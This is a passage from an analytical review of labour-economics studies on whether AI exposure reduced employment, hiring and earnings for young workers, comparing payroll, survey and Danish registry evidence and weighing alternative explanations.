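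The size of the decline may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points relative to the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 5.5-point decline to a 1.1-point increase. The declines in professional, information and financial services are similar in the two sources, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs gaining 25 points. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of this. I would trust the payroll figures for office-based industries but not apply the 19 percent decline to all young Americans.

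### What else could explain the decline

More detailed intercepts can rule out some explanations, but each set leaves others open.

| Rival explanation | What removes it | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A slowdown that hit all occupations equally | Month intercepts | A slowdown that hit office work harder |
| Firms with many exposed workers overhired in the pandemic | Firm-by-month intercepts | Cuts aimed at exposed jobs within a firm |
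| Demand for a whole occupation fell | Occupation-by-month intercepts, comparing young workers with older ones | A hiring freeze, which hurts young people most |
| Remote work made young office workers harder to train | No standard set of intercepts; this needs a measure of remote work | Errors in that measure |

Occupation-by-month intercepts have a cost, because they also remove any effect of AI that is the same for all ages.

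Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried firm-by-month intercepts and an intercept for each exposure group within each firm. For young workers, the estimates still point to declines in exposed occupations, but their precision varies between samples. They were also more sensitive to data-cleaning choices than the simple comparison was. Earlier versions of the study based the headline figure on these estimates, and it was 13 percent in July 2025. The new headline figure of 19 percent is estimated without these controls, so part of the increase comes from the change of method.

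The two research teams disagree about interest rates partly because they ask different questions. Frank's team let the effect of rates grow with an occupation's AI exposure, so a shock to office work that coincided with higher rates would count as an effect of rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used a separate score for how strongly each occupation responds to rates. Construction scores high and most office work scores low, so the score could hardly have explained a decline in office jobs. They acknowledge that it also comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

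Excluding computer occupations leaves the decline in young workers' employment almost unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. These checks matter because technology firms had reasons besides AI to hire less. They had hired heavily during the pandemic, and from 2022 a US tax rule made them deduct the cost of software development over five years instead of immediately.

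Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for it greatly weakens the link, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to payroll data, exposure still predicted a fall in the young share of new hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, or because they defined junior workers by role instead of age.

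Other 2026 studies are also divided. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found similar patterns by age and industry in government records, and found that interest rates played only a limited role. Frank and colleagues cite Federal Reserve Bank of New York researchers who found that job adverts for exposed occupations began falling before ChatGPT's release, and fell about equally for junior and senior roles. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior adverts should have fallen faster.

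### Unemployment and earnings

Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, used data from January 2010 to August 2025 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate. They counted an occupation as exposed if the share of its tasks that appear in Claude conversations was above the median. In a model with an intercept for each occupation and for each month, exposure raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points and weekly earnings by $96 in 2010 prices.

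The unemployment result fails the parallel-trends check. Less exposed occupations have higher unemployment in bad times, and the years before ChatGPT include both the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Unemployment in the less exposed occupations therefore had further to fall, which probably made more exposed occupations look worse by comparison.

Chen and colleagues responded with synthetic difference-in-differences. The method matches each exposed occupation with a weighted mix of less exposed ones whose outcome followed a similar path before ChatGPT. It also gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict the later ones, then runs the usual regression with both sets of weights. The effect on unemployment shrinks to 0.2 points, while the effect on earnings stays at $89 a week.

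The earnings gain may come partly from a change in how the survey records high pay. Until April 2024, it recorded weekly pay above $2,884 as $2,884. Since then, it has recorded the highest earners' pay as the average for the top 3 percent. The paper mentions this change but describes no correction for it. If a tenth of workers in an exposed occupation were above the old limit and their recorded pay rose by $1,300, the occupation's average would rise by $130, or about $90 in 2010 prices, without anyone getting a raise. Matching on earlier trends can't remove a change that happened in 2024. Dropping the data from April 2024 onwards would be a simple test.

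LinkedIn data on new graduates suggest the opposite. Frank and colleagues estimate that before ChatGPT, first jobs with one standard deviation more exposure had salaries 0.089 standard deviations higher. Afterwards, the premium was 0.027. Their regression includes fixed effects for state, industry, university, field of study, degree type and graduation year. But the salaries are a model's estimates based on job titles and other details, so they may not capture real changes in pay.

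Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic used the same government survey with the company's own measure of Claude use. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent whose occupations had no recorded coverage. They found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the two groups since ChatGPT, though they could have detected only a change of about one percentage point or more.

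The monthly rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started exposed jobs fell by 14 percent compared with 2022, a barely statistically significant change. There was no such fall for older workers. TechInformed reported that Anthropic later corrected the chart of this result because the labels for the two groups had been swapped.

Hiring in an occupation can slow without raising its unemployment rate, because the survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Someone who has never worked has no occupation, so a graduate who can't find a first job as an analyst won't raise the unemployment rate for analysts. Some graduates may also have gone back to university or taken a less exposed job.

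### Danish workers who use chatbots

To study adoption instead of exposure, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. They linked the answers to official monthly pay records up to December 2024. Their main regression is

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\delta_{o(i)t}+\beta_t A_i+\text{controls}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

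where $A_i$ is 1 if worker $i$ uses chatbots and $\beta_t$ is the difference in month $t$, relative to November 2022. Each worker has an intercept, and so does each occupation in each month. The controls let pay trends differ by age, sex and experience.

Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to, but this gap existed before ChatGPT did. Once the worker intercepts remove it, the effect on earnings is close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This holds even for daily users and for people who say they save more than an hour a day. Users were more likely to have changed occupation, but too few did so to raise average earnings.

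Humlum and Vestergaard made the same kind of comparison between workplaces. Early-career employment also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Encouragement reduced the share of early-career workers at those workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, they calculate that adoption could explain at most $0.43\times0.33\approx0.14$ points of a total decline of about 0.6 points.

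That limit is too tight, because many people used chatbots without encouragement. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), 83 percent of workers had used them at workplaces that encouraged it, and so had 47 percent elsewhere. If the effect is proportional to use, the comparison captures only the effect of a 36-point difference, while average use was about 62 percent. The upper limit then becomes

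$$0.33\times\frac{62}{36}\approx0.57\text{ points}$$

or nearly the whole decline. The best estimate is still zero, but the data rule out much less than the 0.14 suggests.

The occupation-by-month intercepts also remove anything that affects users and non-users equally. If employers stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it, this comparison would miss the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20 percent share of all Danish hours and earnings, and that 99.5 percent of non-users reported no effect on their pay. Both findings are good evidence against a large effect on existing workers, but they provide little evidence about people who were never hired. The data stop in 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

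### Whether the exposure index matters

These results depend less on the choice of index than on the choice of outcome, age group or controls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other indices, including one built from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. With each index, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. Frank and colleagues found the same early deterioration with other indices, including one based on Claude usage.

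Whether an index separates automation from help matters more. When the payroll researchers included both measures and total Claude usage, one standard deviation more automation was associated with 9.8 percentage points lower employment growth for the youngest workers. Use that helps people had no significant effect on this group and was associated with slightly higher growth for workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part. But Chen and colleagues found similar results for unemployment and earnings whichever kind of use they measured.

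Agreement among the indices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rank office work near the top and physical work near the bottom, so any shock to office work would show up in all of them. In Anthropic's comparison, before ChatGPT's release, the most exposed workers earned 47 percent more than workers with no exposure, and 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed group.
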